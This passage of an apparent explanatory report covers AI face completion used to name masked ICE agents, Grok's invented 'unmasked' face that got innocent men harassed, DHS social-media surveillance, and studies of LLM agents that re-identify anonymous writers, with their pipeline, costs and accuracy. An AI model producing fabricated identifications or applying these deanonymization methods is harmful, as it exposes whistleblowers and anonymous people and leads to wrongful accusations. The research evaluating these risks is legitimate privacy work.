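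Inside access made these findings possible but harder to check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Anyone can compare the Midas Project's account of a framework with the framework itself, but for much of the November estimate, readers have to trust METR's judgement and its independence from a company that controlled what METR could see and publish.

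### Executives, employees and sources

Researchers who track safety commitments study companies, but some of their evidence comes from individuals. Using Altman's post about GPT-5.3-Codex raises no privacy problem, because he was announcing an official rating as chief executive. The same is true of Karnofsky's and Kaplan's explanations of a policy they were publicly defending.

Employees without a public role are a harder case. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, the month before. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. To settle the question, a tracker would do better to ask OpenAI how many people now do the work and who approves it than to follow the team's job titles on LinkedIn. The finding would hold without naming any junior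 employee. Following job titles would mean building profiles of researchers who had promised the public nothing, and a changed title can't show whether someone left in protest, moved to a related team or wanted a different job.

Lists of employees can also endanger people. In November 2025, OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside their offices after a reported threat from someone previously associated with an anti-AI protest group. The reports didn't concern any tracker's work, but they are still a reason to leave names and workplaces out of a finding that doesn't need them.

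A company may be able to identify a whistleblower from what they reveal. If only six people knew that OpenAI had skipped a test, for example, publishing that fact would narrow the search to those six even if the tracker withheld the source's name. The tracker can protect the source by looking for a public document that establishes the same point, or by waiting until more people know. An AI tool that summarises interviews could still expose the source by including a date or job title that the tracker had meant to leave out.

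Companies can also use the courts to find out whom their critics talk to. In 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed several non-profit groups, including the Midas Project and Encode, an AI policy group. OpenAI was defending a lawsuit by Musk, a co-founder, over its plans to become a more conventional business. Johnston said OpenAI had demanded information about the Midas Project's contacts with journalists, congressional offices and former employees. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said the company had asked for private messages about SB 53, which Encode was supporting. Both considered the demands an attempt to intimidate critics.

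OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, responded that Encode had supported Musk's position in a court filing in the case, and that the company wanted to know who was funding its opponents and whether they were working with Musk. Both groups said Musk did not fund them. It is reasonable to ask an organisation that intervenes in a lawsuit about its funding, but asking for its contacts with former employees goes much further, because it could expose people who had spoken in confidence.

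The Berkeley Protocol's rule against collecting more than an investigation needs helps protect sources, because a court can order a tracker to hand over its records of sources but not records it never made. The tracker has to decide in advance what not to record, since destroying evidence after a subpoena arrives can be a crime.

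## Identifying immigration agents, and the government's monitoring of its critics

OpenAI used subpoenas to find out whom its critics had been talking to. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has used them to identify its critics. Some of those critics have used AI to identify people who work for the department. The dispute is mostly about Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the DHS agency that arrests and deports immigrants, whose agents often wear masks on duty. *Can States Prohibit Federal Law Enforcement from Masking on the Job?* (Lavender, 2025) describes an arrest in March 2025 by six agents in masks and street clothes. Someone who wants to complain about an arrest like that may not know which agents made it.

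### ICE List

An Irish activist living in the Netherlands founded the website ICE List in June 2025. Within a few months it had published the names of more than 100 ICE employees, from field agents to office staff. The founder estimated that at least 20 of them had worn masks in videos of arrests, according to Ng's *AI is unmasking ICE officers. Can Washington do anything about it?* To identify masked officials, software generated a guess at each covered face, volunteers used the image to search for similar faces online, and other volunteers checked the results before the site published a name.

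The founder said that about 60% of the matches were wrong before those checks. At that rate, 50 matches would have included about 20 agents and 30 strangers. If the checks then removed nine in ten of the strangers and kept every agent, the site would have published 23 names, three of them wrong. The founder gave no error rate for the names that passed, so the real figure could be better or worse.

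Journalism codes recommend asking people for a reply before naming them, but this works badly as a check on the identification of immigration agents. ICE did not comment on whether the names were right. An agency that wants to keep its agents anonymous has a reason not to correct mistakes, because each denial would narrow the search for the real agent.

Manríquez reported in *Reverse Palantir* (2026) that in January 2026 a DHS employee gave the founder details of roughly 4,500 people who worked for ICE and the Border Patrol. About 2,000 were frontline agents and 2,500 were support staff. The site already had about 2,000 names, so the leak more than tripled its database. Hours after the founder announced plans to publish the new names, someone flooded the site with traffic and knocked it offline for several days. The founder suspected that someone in the United States had paid for the attack,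 but offered no proof.

One employee had leaked a staff list, which supplied far more names than the AI-generated faces did. A staff list is good evidence that someone works for ICE, but it doesn't show what that person did. A correct face match can connect an agent to a particular act because it starts with a video of an arrest. The leaked names were therefore the least useful on the site for investigating misconduct, even though they were the most reliable. More than half belonged to people who didn't make arrests.

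The founder told Ng that the site left out addresses and contact details, and discouraged doxxing because it would undermine the campaign. But he acknowledged that a name alone could lead someone to an officer's personal data. His volunteers' sources are also more intrusive than the published list suggests. Hotel staff had sent in guest lists, and baristas had photographed names on coffee cups. A hotel collects names to rent out rooms, and its guest list shows where people are sleeping. Passing that list to activists violates the norms of that setting, even if the guest is an ICE agent.

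Some of ICE List's aims justify collecting names better than others. Its founder called the site a "public boycott portal" that communities could use to refuse service to ICE staff, and also hoped to give its data to lawmakers in 2028. A boycott requires only people's names and employer, and it affects them off duty as well. Legal accountability depends on evidence about particular arrests, which prosecutors can investigate without anyone publishing names online. *ICE Agents Hid Behind Masks Under Trump. Europeans Published Their Names Online* (Manríquez, 2026) reports that the project's volunteers have also gathered such evidence. They started a wiki linking agents to raids and vehicles, and sent photographs and video to New York's attorney general.

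### The wrong face in Minneapolis

On 7 January 2026, a masked ICE agent shot and killed Renee Good, a 37-year-old US citizen, in her car in Minneapolis. Bystanders filmed the shooting, and users on X soon asked xAI's chatbot Grok to "unmask" the agent. Grok generated pictures of a man without a mask in the same uniform. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* reports that one picture spread that evening along with a name of unclear origin. By the next morning, people were directing their anger at two men with that name who had nothing to do with the shooting.

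One of the men was a gun shop owner in Missouri who had never been to Minnesota. He woke up to find people attacking him on his Facebook page. His resemblance to the man in the pictures, reported in *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* (Tuquero, 2026), probably made the accusation more convincing. Meta then removed his personal account and quickly denied his appeal. The other man was the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune, which was covering the shooting and suspected a "coordinated online disinformation campaign".

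Several news outlets had correctly identified the agent by 8 January. Vice President JD Vance and Kristi Noem, then the DHS secretary, had both mentioned that a car had dragged the agent the previous June, and Vance's description matched a federal court filing that named the officer. This was aggregation too, but each fact came from an official source, and readers could check the name in the filing without seeing the agent's face.

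The codes' tests support naming an agent who has killed someone while on duty, if the name is correct, but not posting an unrelated person's name beside an AI-generated face.

### Why the model invents the face

A mask hides the nose, mouth and jaw, so a video of a masked man contains almost no information about their shape. An image model fills in a lower face that would look normal with the visible eyes and forehead. It samples from p(hidden | visible), the probability of each possible lower face given the visible part, and it learned those probabilities from pictures of other people. The model generates one face in sharp detail, but many others are plausible, and it may generate a different one on another attempt.

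Suppose 1,000 men have eyes and foreheads that fit the video equally well. Without other evidence, each has a one in 1,000 chance of being the agent. The model then adds a chin, and a search engine ranks the men by how closely their chins match it. The top-ranked man's photograph may look strikingly similar to the generated picture, but the model made up the chin, so his chance of being the agent is still one in 1,000.

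The data processing inequality, a result in information theory, means that a program's output can't contain more information about an unknown fact than its input did. Sharpening a blurred number plate or completing a masked face may make the picture easier to look at, but the new details are not new evidence. Hany Farid, a specialist in digital images at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that an enhanced face could be clear and still be "devoid of reality with respect to biometric identification".

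Some matches from completed faces will still be right. Eyes and eyebrows differ between people, and a search engine designed for whole faces may make better use of them once the picture has a mouth and chin. This could explain how ICE List found the right person about 40% of the time. Its founder also told Ng that his experts could "reveal a face using AI" if 35% of it was visible. The software can draw a whole face from that much, but the drawing shows what the agent looks like only if the generated part happens to be accurate.

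Police have made the same mistake. Ng cites a 2019 study by Georgetown Law's privacy centre, which found that US police departments had run altered photographs and artists' sketches through face recognition to look for suspects. Techdirt's *Activists Are Using AI To ‘Identify’ ICE Officers* opposes ICE List's method, although its author despises ICE's masks. The author expects activists to ignore false matches, as police have, which would hurt innocent people and give legislators a reason to reserve the technology for the government.

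ICE List's volunteers at least treated a match as something to check. In Minneapolis, one user requested a picture and within hours another user was using it as evidence, though nobody had been responsible for checking it.

### Subpoenas and dossiers

In August 2026, the Wall Street Journal published an investigation of how ICE finds people who criticise it online. Raw Story's *ICE builds round-the-clock hunt to unmask online accounts* (2026) summarises the Journal's account of contractors who search social media day and night for posts they consider a threat to agents or to ICE's mission. The contractors compile dossiers that can include the poster's name, date of birth, employer, Social Security number and vehicle records. Talking Points Memo's *REVEALED* quotes the Journal's main figures, which are based on quite different kinds of evidence.

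| Finding | The Journal's basis |
|---|---|
| DHS sent hundreds of subpoenas to social media companies | People familiar with the matter |
| The programme calls for monitoring nearly 20 social sites | An official notice |
| ICE investigated at least 131 incidents of doxxing and threats from January 2025 to March 2026 | A court declaration |
| ICE's spending on surveillance technology and consultants rose 57% in a year, to $258 million | The Journal's own analysis |
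| Ten people resisted attempts to unmask them | The Journal's own reporting |

The official notice and the court declaration are the strongest evidence because they come from the government's side. The number of subpoenas is less certain because unnamed people reported it, and only as "hundreds".

DHS used administrative subpoenas and grand jury subpoenas. It can issue an administrative subpoena without asking a judge first, but the company that receives it can object. Reddit objected when DHS asked about 11 accounts that had criticised federal actions, and DHS eventually withdrew the requests. Grand jury subpoenas are part of a criminal investigation and are harder to fight. For the ten people the Journal identified, judges had upheld grand jury subpoenas in four cases, DHS had abandoned three cases, and three were pending. Prosecutors had filed no charges in the four cases with upheld subpoenas.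 A critic can therefore lose anonymity without a trial at which to argue that the post was lawful.

ICE's Office of Professional Responsibility, which traditionally investigates misconduct by ICE's own agents, leads this work. A person who complains about an agent therefore now depends on an office that also investigates ICE's critics. A New York man says in a lawsuit that officers from this office came to his home in June 2026 and later tracked him down while he was travelling. He had sent ICE's acting director a critical email that contained no threat. The officers wanted him to sign a "Warning Notice" about his speech, and he refused.

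DHS denies trying to suppress speech and says it investigates only credible threats. Some of the danger is real, since prosecutors have won convictions over threatening posts. DHS also cites an 8,000% rise in death threats against agents since President Trump took office, but the percentage doesn't show how many there were. It could mean a rise from two threats to 162, or from 20 to 1,620. DHS could support its case much better by publishing the counts and explaining what it treats as a threat.

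The Christian Science Monitor and researchers at UC Berkeley published a second investigation on 1 December 2026. According to *ICE Deploying Tech to Monitor Social Media Constantly* (Wilkins, 2026), they obtained documents describing a plan to watch "all social media activities" in real time. ICE also wanted contractors to write daily summaries of "negative references to ICE". This is hard to reconcile with DHS's statement that it looks only at credible threats, because most negative references to an agency are ordinary criticism.

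Maxwell's *UC Berkeley Investigation Finds ICE Plans to Monitor Social Media Users* (2026) reports that the programme lets contractors create profiles that include people's locations and deleted messages. Focal News' *ICE Contractors Authorized to Track Social Media in Real Time* (2026) reports that it also allows face recognition and psychological profiles. Both articles describe what contractors may do and don't establish how many people ICE has profiled this way.

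Even a filter that looked only for threats would mostly find something else, as the Medicaid searches did, because true threats are a tiny share of posts about ICE. Someone then has to decide which flagged posts are dangerous. In an article that ScheerPost republished as *Always Watching* (2025), an Indiana University researcher expected private analysts using AI to make many of those decisions. The researcher also warned that people who know contractors are watching will censor themselves, and cited a sharp fall in visits to Wikipedia's articles on terrorism after the 2013 revelations about US surveillance. People who post under their own names may be even more cautious, since those readers were only looking up public information.

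AI companies have caught people linked to other governments seeking similar tools. In February 2025, OpenAI reported banning accounts, apparently from China, that had used ChatGPT to debug code and write sales material for a tool that collected posts about protests in Western countries. The tool seemed to run on a version of Meta's Llama, a model anyone can download, so closing the ChatGPT accounts would not have stopped it. That October, OpenAI reported banning accounts with apparent links to Chinese government entities, including some that had asked ChatGPT for proposals for large-scale social media monitoring. Such reports cover only the users a company notices, and a government contractor may avoid notice by describing the same product as ordinary brand monitoring.

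### Face recognition on the street

ICE has also identified people who watch its agents in person. In KQED's *Federal Agents Deploy High Tech to Track Protesters*, a New York Times reporter described a Minneapolis woman who had followed an ICE agent's car in January 2026 to warn her neighbours. The agent pulled over, addressed her by her first name and told her she would be arrested if she kept following. A few days later, DHS revoked her membership of a programme that speeds up airport security checks, without explanation.

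The woman didn't know how the agent had learned her name, but he might have used face recognition or a number plate reader. The reporter had talked to just over a dozen people whom agents had either addressed by name or told they had been identified by face recognition. Their accounts are good evidence that the practice exists, but there are too few to show how common it is. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, said that the First Amendment protects people who watch and photograph officers in public, as long as they don't interfere.

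Agents use an app called Mobile Fortify, which compares a photograph of someone's face with government records. 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* describes a border official's testimony about a woman detained in Oregon. The app gave two names for her, both wrong. ICE had told lawmakers that the app provided a "definitive" determination of immigration status and that agents should trust it over a birth certificate.

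The app's two errors with one woman show that its results aren't definitive, but not how often it fails. ICE had real photographs of her uncovered face, so AI didn't have to generate any part of it. The founder of ICE List volunteered that most of his raw matches were wrong. The Times reporter said the public didn't know the error rate of ICE's app or which pictures it searched.

The two sides use similar technology, but different rules should apply to them because an agent making an arrest is using the power of the state, while someone who films it is exercising a right. The consequences of a mistake also differ. A wrongly named agent may face abuse and danger from strangers, which is serious and hard to undo. When ICE misidentifies someone, its agents may use their legal authority to send that person to a detention centre. That is a reason to require a published error rate and independent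 evidence before ICE acts on a match.

### ZeroFox and the leaked staff directory

In July 2026, ICE hired ZeroFox, a company that uses AI to look for leaked data online. HigherGov (2026), a database of government contracts, lists a one-year contract worth up to $14.6 million to provide software licences to ICE's investigators. At the end of August, ICE's acting director told all employees that ZeroFox would support a "Doxing Mitigation Initiative" to protect them and their families. The contract's public description mentions law enforcement operations and investigations, but not the protection of staff.

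Some employees weren't reassured. The Intercept's *ICE Is Paying a Controversial AI Firm to Hide the Identities* (2026) quotes an ICE official who said the programme sounded like "inside surveillance" and feared that it could expose whistleblowers. A cybersecurity researcher thought this plausible. For example, ICE's leaders could give certain employees a piece of information and watch for it to reach a reporter. There is no evidence that ICE has done so, but a company that searches for leaks about agents will also collect clues about who the leakers are. Neither ICE nor ZeroFox answered The Intercept's questions.

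ZeroFox also has a poor record of judging who is dangerous. In 2015, it sent police in Baltimore a list of "threat actors" that classified peaceful protest organisers as physical threats. Its co-founders said the classifications probably reflected how many followers the organisers had, and that "physical" meant they were active offline.

ZeroFox's work became more visible in October 2026, when the non-profit Distributed Denial of Secrets published records on more than 41,000 DHS employees and contractors. The hackers who obtained the records said they were responding to the DHS secretary's promise to step up ICE operations. Reuters' *Leak website releases data on thousands of US Homeland Security employees* (2026) reports that the records included names, phone numbers and email addresses, and covered officials in sensitive fields such as human intelligence. Anyone could search the records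 with a tool called Icepick.

ZeroFox asked FlokiNET, the company hosting the data, to remove it, and FlokiNET refused. *Leaked DHS employee archive, Icepick, faces challenges to stay online* (Starks, 2026) quotes both companies. FlokiNET argued that doxxing means publishing private details about private people, while the archive listed the work identities of officials using public authority. ZeroFox replied that the employees' duties didn't matter, because the data was stolen and "identifies and locates real people".

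Neither definition separates accountability from exposure very well. ZeroFox's definition would also rule out publishing the Syrian colonel's name from leaked security files. FlokiNET's argument depends on who is in the database. Manríquez cites an early count of 21,329 records from Customs and Border Protection, 10,019 from ICE and its investigative branch, and 6,245 from the agency that handles citizenship applications. Starks (2026), in *Leak site publishes data on more than 41,000 DHS employees*, also confirmed that the data included staff of the federal cybersecurity agency, who did not carry out deportations. Some of them had left the agency years before.

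The records had public value. They showed which employees belonged to which internal groups, and the magazine Reason used them to report on ICE staff working inside US military commands. A researcher who files public records requests told Starks that having officials' email addresses often determines whether a request produces results or the agency stonewalls it. But group membership doesn't prove that someone used a particular surveillance tool or took part in an operation. Some groups had labels such as "Undercover Operations", so a searchable directory could also endanger people whose work depends on concealment. Reporters could have studied how the department was organised without giving everyone a way to look up its staff.

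Trying to remove the data achieved little. The company that registered Icepick's web address suspended it, but the site returned at another address. Distributed Denial of Secrets released a version that people could run on their own computers. As with the Medicaid file, nobody could withdraw the records once other people had copies. ICE List said it would add enforcement staff from the leak only after confirming them. This is more careful than publishing everyone, but it doesn't affect the copies held elsewhere.

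### Masks, names and badge numbers

The best argument for making agents identifiable is that nobody can hold an unidentified agent responsible, whether by suing over an unlawful arrest or by bringing criminal charges. Masks also make it easier for criminals to pose as agents. After the Minneapolis shooting, DHS defended the agent's conduct but refused to name him. When the government withholds a name in a case that serious, people will look for it in other ways, and some will find the wrong name. Compulsory identification would therefore protect bystanders such as the gun shop owner as well as the people agents arrest.

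An ICE spokesperson told Ng that masks are "for safety, not secrecy". The agency's strongest argument for anonymity concerns agents' home lives. Data brokers sell personal information about most Americans, so a name can lead quickly to an address, where an agent's partner and children may live. Accountability for an arrest doesn't require exposing them to strangers. An online list also stays up long after anger about a particular raid has faded, and the person who eventually acts on it may be someone its founder would condemn.

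Supporters of ICE can point to actual violence. The Blaze's *Doxxing danger* connects ICE List with a 413% surge in assaults on officers. The Blaze's *No, ICE isn’t terrorizing innocent families with social media surveillance* mentions a deadly shooting at an ICE facility in Texas and a man who tried to ram Coast Guard members with a truck in California. Both attacks took place at government sites, which people can find without a list of names, and masks offer little protection against an attack on a building. The two attacks are evidence that some people want to hurt federal officers, but much weaker evidence that published names led to the attacks.

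Badge numbers could meet much of the need for both accountability and agents' safety. Each agent would wear a number large enough for cameras to record, and a complainant would report it. A court, an independent inspector or someone else outside ICE could match the number to a name and release the name if the case required it, but a stranger could not easily use the number to find the agent's house. Researchers could also use AI to find the same number in videos of several arrests, which would reveal a pattern of misconduct without identifying anyone.

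The scheme would fail if agents covered their numbers or if only ICE held the list matching numbers to names. An agency that refuses to name an agent after a killing might also refuse to look up a number, and the office that would normally handle the complaint is now busy with the agency's critics. Access through a court is therefore essential. The list could also leak, and it would be an obvious target after two large breaches in one year.

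Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, argued for stronger data protection instead of masks or bans on naming officers. If people could have their home addresses removed from commercial databases, a published name would be less dangerous. Removing addresses would also protect judges and private people who have been wrongly accused. It would take longer to help than a mask does, because old copies would still circulate, but it would let people identify the agents who arrest them, which masks prevent.

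### What the law allows

California passed two laws in 2025 on identifying officers. The No Secret Police Act banned masks. The No Vigilantes Act required officers without uniforms to display their agency and a "name or badge number" (Lucas, 2026, *9th Circuit Delivers Major Setback to California’s Anti-ICE Law*). Agents who worried about their families could therefore have complied by showing a badge number instead of a name.

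Federal courts blocked both laws. In February 2026, District Judge Christina Snyder found that the mask ban probably discriminated against federal officers, because it didn't cover state police. Bloomberg Law's *ICE Can Wear Masks In State, Judge Rules* (2026) reports that she thought the identification rules were probably lawful. In April, the Ninth Circuit appeals court disagreed about the identification rules. It held that a state can't directly regulate the federal government's work under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law override state law. Washington Examiner's *Appeals court blocks California law barring immigration officers from wearing masks* (2026) quotes the court's conclusion that such a law is void "irrespective of the degree" to which it interferes. The ruling concerned the law's section on identification, although the headline refers to masks.

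In October, the appeals court reversed Snyder's ruling on identification. On 17 November, she permanently barred California from enforcing either law against federal agents (Velie, 2026, *Judge bars California from unmasking ICE agents*).

The appeals court objected to California's rule because a state had made it. The court didn't decide whether anonymous policing is safe or wise, and it declined California's April request to consider the effect on public safety, as Times of San Diego's *9th Circuit Blocks California Limits on Anonymous Immigration Agents* (2026) reports. Congress could require badge numbers without facing the same objection, and some Democrats have proposed the VISIBLE Act, which would make ICE officials identify themselves clearly.

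| Law or bill | Effect | Status |
|---|---|---|
| No Secret Police Act, California | Bans masks | Blocked for federal agents in February 2026, permanently in November |
| No Vigilantes Act, California | Requires an agency and a name or badge number | Blocked for federal agents in April 2026, permanently in November |
| VISIBLE Act, US | Would require clear identification | Proposed in Congress in 2025 |
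| Protecting Law Enforcement from Doxxing Act, US | Would punish naming a federal officer in order to obstruct an investigation or immigration operation | Introduced in June 2025 and still a proposal in February 2026 |
| Ohio bill | Would make doxxing police officers a felony | Proposed in autumn 2026 |
| Doxxing offence, Netherlands | Punishes sharing identifying data in order to frighten, harass or seriously hinder someone at work | In force since January 2024 |

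Senator Marsha Blackburn introduced the federal anti-doxxing bill after the Nashville mayor's office published agents' names. The maximum penalty would be five years in prison. The bill will lapse unless both houses pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

The intent requirement should protect a newspaper that names an agent after a shooting, because the newspaper wants to inform the public. That protection would be weaker if prosecutors interpreted obstruction broadly. Raw Story reports that the administration treats organised doxxing of officers as domestic terrorism, and has stretched that label to cover people who film agents at work. Because the bill concerns names, it could also punish someone who published an officer's name but no address, while data brokers could still sell the address. Blackburn has criticised the government's use of face recognition. Her spokesperson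 told Ng that she opposes the public using it to identify ICE officials but supports its use by police.

Roebuck (2026) reports in *Ohio bill would make doxxing officers a felony* that the bill followed a case in which a police officer faced a nationwide backlash online even though an inquiry had cleared him. That is a fair reason to protect officers' homes, but it would be a poor reason to conceal their names, because people can't judge whether an inquiry was fair if they don't know whom it cleared.

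The Dutch offence could matter more to ICE List, because its founder lives in the Netherlands. It carries up to two years in prison and also depends on intent. Under that test, it is easy to defend publishing an agent's name to support a complaint about an arrest, but harder to defend publishing it so that hotels and cafés will turn the agent away, because a prosecutor could argue that the purpose was to harass. The founder told Manríquez he had been advised that EU data protection law allows his collection, as work in the public interest and as an archive of evidence. He had met no resistance from Dutch authorities by February 2026, but a court could still disagree with him. The GDPR gives extra protection to face data used to identify people, and the exemption for journalism would be easier to claim for a documented arrest than for a list of support staff.

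## Experiments in identifying anonymous writers

Re-identification means linking an anonymous or pseudonymous text or account to a real person. DHS can subpoena the company that hosts an anonymous account to find out who runs it, though the company can object, as Reddit did. A subpoena is unnecessary if the posts contain enough clues to identify the writer. Investigators have long re-identified people by hand, and in 2026 several research groups measured how well AI models do it.

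### From film ratings to ordinary prose

Netflix released a large set of film ratings for a contest, with numbers in place of customers' names. In a classic 2008 result, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that a handful of ratings could be enough to match a customer to a public profile on IMDb, a film website.

Their method compared the films two profiles had in common, allowed for small differences in scores and dates, and gave rare films more weight. Lermen and colleagues use a version for comparison that gives a film with c ratings a weight of 1/log(1 + c), so a film with 9 ratings counts five times as much as one with 99,999. The classical method accepts the closest match only if it is clearly ahead of the runner-up.

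Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave AI agents the same task with plain-language instructions. Each agent had to find one customer among 1,000, using a few of that customer's ratings with some errors added. With eight ratings, the old method and the agents all succeeded at least 97% of the time. With only two, GPT-5 succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for the old method and 53% for Claude 4.5. The agents saved the work of designing a matching program but weren't reliably more accurate.

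The old method also needs data in a table, such as a list of films with scores. Most forum writing is prose, and turning it into a table took too long to be worthwhile for most accounts.

### Accounts with known answers

Testing re-identification on prose raises an ethical problem. Researchers need the right answer to score a guess, but finding it for a truly anonymous person would expose them. Lermen and colleagues avoided this in two ways. They found people who had already identified themselves, removed names, links and usernames from their profiles, and tested whether a model could link the profiles back to them. They also split one user's posts into two sets and tested whether a model could tell that both came from the same person.

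The main test of the search agent covered 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. The agent received an edited summary of each person's posts and searched the web for a name. It named 226 people correctly and 25 incorrectly, and gave no name for 86. The published counts leave one person out. Of the names the agent gave, 90% were right (precision), and it correctly identified 67% of all the people in the test (recall). The agent cost $1 to $4 per profile.

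At the same rates, a search of 10,000 accounts would cost $10,000 to $40,000 and produce about 7,400 names, about 740 of them wrong. Many of the people wrongly named would have jobs or careers similar to the real writer's, which would make the accusations more believable.

Two smaller tests on Reddit had weaker results. Among 25 academics, the agent named 13 correctly and 5 incorrectly, a precision of 72%. Among 36 people who had posted about software careers, it named 9 correctly and 1 incorrectly, and gave no name for the other 26. Many of them had written only generic comments about the industry that thousands of people could have written.

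### The four stages of matching

It is hard to tell how much of an agent's success comes from the model and how much from the search engine it uses. Lermen and colleagues therefore built a separate system that looks for matches within a fixed collection of accounts. It has four stages:

1. **Extract.** A model turns each person's posts into a summary of facts about them, such as their work and interests.
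2. **Search.** The system finds the candidates whose summaries are most similar.
3. **Reason.** A model compares the closest candidates in more detail and picks the likeliest, or none.
4. **Calibrate.** The system scores its confidence in each match and discards those below a chosen threshold.

In the largest test across two sites, the researchers searched about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles.

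| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Similarity search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Full system | 54.2% | 45.1% |

At 99% precision, the full system found about 445 of the 987 people and made four or five mistakes, while the adapted Netflix method found one person. Most of the improvement came from having a model compare the candidates. For example, two engineers in the same city may have very similar summaries, but a model can detect that one graduated ten years before the other.

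The comparison slightly favors the full system because the Netflix method wasn't designed to use information about careers and employers. Lermen and colleagues also tested both methods on Reddit users who discussed films in different communities, which is much closer to the Netflix method's original task. The full system still did better, but its recall at 99% precision was only 2.8%, compared with zero for the Netflix method.

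Matching gets harder as the number of candidates grows, but only gradually. In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90% precision fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000. The researchers roughly project 45% for a million candidates.

### When the right person isn't there

Everyone in the LinkedIn test had a Hacker News account in the collection. Someone trying to identify an anonymous writer outside a test often can't know whether the collection includes that person's writing under another name. The New York Times had this problem when it searched old mailing lists for Bitcoin's creator, who may never have posted there under another name.

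Lermen and colleagues give a formula for how missing matches affect precision. In slightly simpler notation, it is:

precision = πr / (πr + πw + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the share of people who have a match in the collection. The system matches a share r of those people correctly and a share w incorrectly. For people with no match, any answer is wrong, and the system gives one in a share f of cases.

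Suppose r is 50%, w is 2% and f is 3%, and someone searches for 10,000 people. If all of them have a match, the system gives 5,000 right answers and 200 wrong ones, a precision of 96%. If only 100 of them have a match, it gives 50 right answers and 299 wrong ones, 297 of them for people with no match. Precision falls to 14%, even though r, w and f are unchanged.

A cautious searcher can compensate by accepting only the surest matches. Lermen and colleagues report that their system could still find about 9% of the people who had a match, at 90% precision, even if only one person in 10,000 had one. The evidence for this is thin. In a search for a million people, 100 would have a match and the system would find nine, so 90% precision would allow only one wrong answer for the other 999,900. The researchers tested about 5,000 people without a match, far too few to measure such a low error rate.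 If the true rate were one in 10,000, their test would probably show no errors, but a search for a million people would produce about 100 wrong answers alongside the nine right ones.

### The scientists in Anthropic's interviews

Researchers have also tried to identify people who really were anonymous. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews that its AI interviewer had conducted with professionals about their use of AI, with some identifying details removed. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, examined the 125 interviews with scientists and found 24 that discussed published work. A model with web search identified the publication in six of them despite safeguards. Each interview took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

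Finding a publication doesn't always identify the speaker. Some of the six were theses or dissertations, which have one author, but a paper with five authors only narrows the search to five people. Li also rejected a seventh match that the model had rated very highly, because the scientist's project was probably still under review. That scientist may become identifiable once the paper comes out, so an interview that is safe when released can become less safe later.

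Lermen and colleagues ran their own agent on 33 scientists who had talked about past research. They judged that it identified nine correctly and two incorrectly, and it refused or gave no name for the other 22. The nine correct identifications are 27% of the 33, but only 7% of all 125 scientists. With no answer key, the researchers checked the matches by hand, and they acknowledge that they can't be sure of the exact accuracy. Ko and colleagues confirmed the identities of six scientists but couldn't tell whether they were the same six as Li's, since neither study published names. *AgentDoxx* (2026), another study of these interviews, notes that its repeated searches on the same transcript could produce different candidates, particularly for people with common jobs.

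The scientists were probably the easiest group to identify, because many described projects they had published. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) applied Li's approach to all 1,250 interviews and kept 53 (about 4%) that had verifiable evidence of the speaker's identity. For some of these, the evidence pointed to a small group, such as a paper's authors, rather than one person.

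Being identified could seriously harm some participants, who had criticised colleagues, admitted to doubts about their own skills, or described uses of AI that might break an employer's or a journal's rules. The interviewer had told participants from the general workforce that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them. Li asked Anthropic to take the data down, at least temporarily, and to ask participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their transcripts, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". The company clarified the dataset's description but had taken no further action by 8 January 2026.

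Participants consented to the release of their words, but few could have known how easily a stranger would connect those words to a name. The AI interviewer's follow-up questions made identification easier by drawing out details that participants hadn't volunteered at first.

### Recognising a writer without a search

The newest models can sometimes name a writer without looking anything up. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models a single text with no web access, no list of candidates and no samples of anyone's writing. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer in 56% of 398 peer reviews whose authorship had never been public. It also gave the right username for 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. This could connect a comment from a throwaway account to years of posts on the same person's main account, though a username is not a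 real name.

Success depended heavily on how much of a person's writing was probably in the model's training data. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, named the author of 92% of short stories by writers it rated as very familiar, and of none of the 91 stories by writers unfamiliar to it. The method therefore threatens academics, columnists and prolific forum users much more than people who have never published anything.

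In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) found a similar dependence with an older model, GPT-4.1. Their agent listed 20 possible authors for each of 1,000 news articles. When it relied on web search and its own knowledge, the list included the real author only 1.2% of the time. When the researchers gave it a database of journalists and their earlier articles, that rose to 78.1%. The models that Desai and colleagues tested seem to have learned similar information in training, at least about people who write a lot.

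Deleting old posts offers little protection against such a model, because existing models have already learned from them.

### How realistic the tests are

CyberScoop notes that the people in Lermen and colleagues' main tests weren't trying hard to protect their privacy. They had linked their own accounts, and people who do that probably reveal more elsewhere. The researchers removed direct identifiers but left in employers, cities and the names of colleagues, which a careful whistleblower would not mention. They accept that recall may be lower for real anonymous accounts.

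The researchers are more confident about precision, and argue that a well-calibrated system should give no answer when a profile contains too little information. Their results only partly support this. The agent's precision fell to 72% for the Reddit academics, although with only 18 names that could be chance. Real accounts may also contain jokes, exaggerations and deliberate false clues, which an edited profile of a cooperative person would rarely include.

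People are also easier to identify the more they write. At 90% precision, the system in the Reddit film test linked 3% of users who had discussed one film in both communities and 48% of those who had discussed ten or more. Someone who posts once from a new account is much harder to identify than someone who has kept the same pseudonym for years. *Ai agents unmask anonymous online accounts* reports that the practical effect may be limited for people who already keep their accounts separate and share few personal details.

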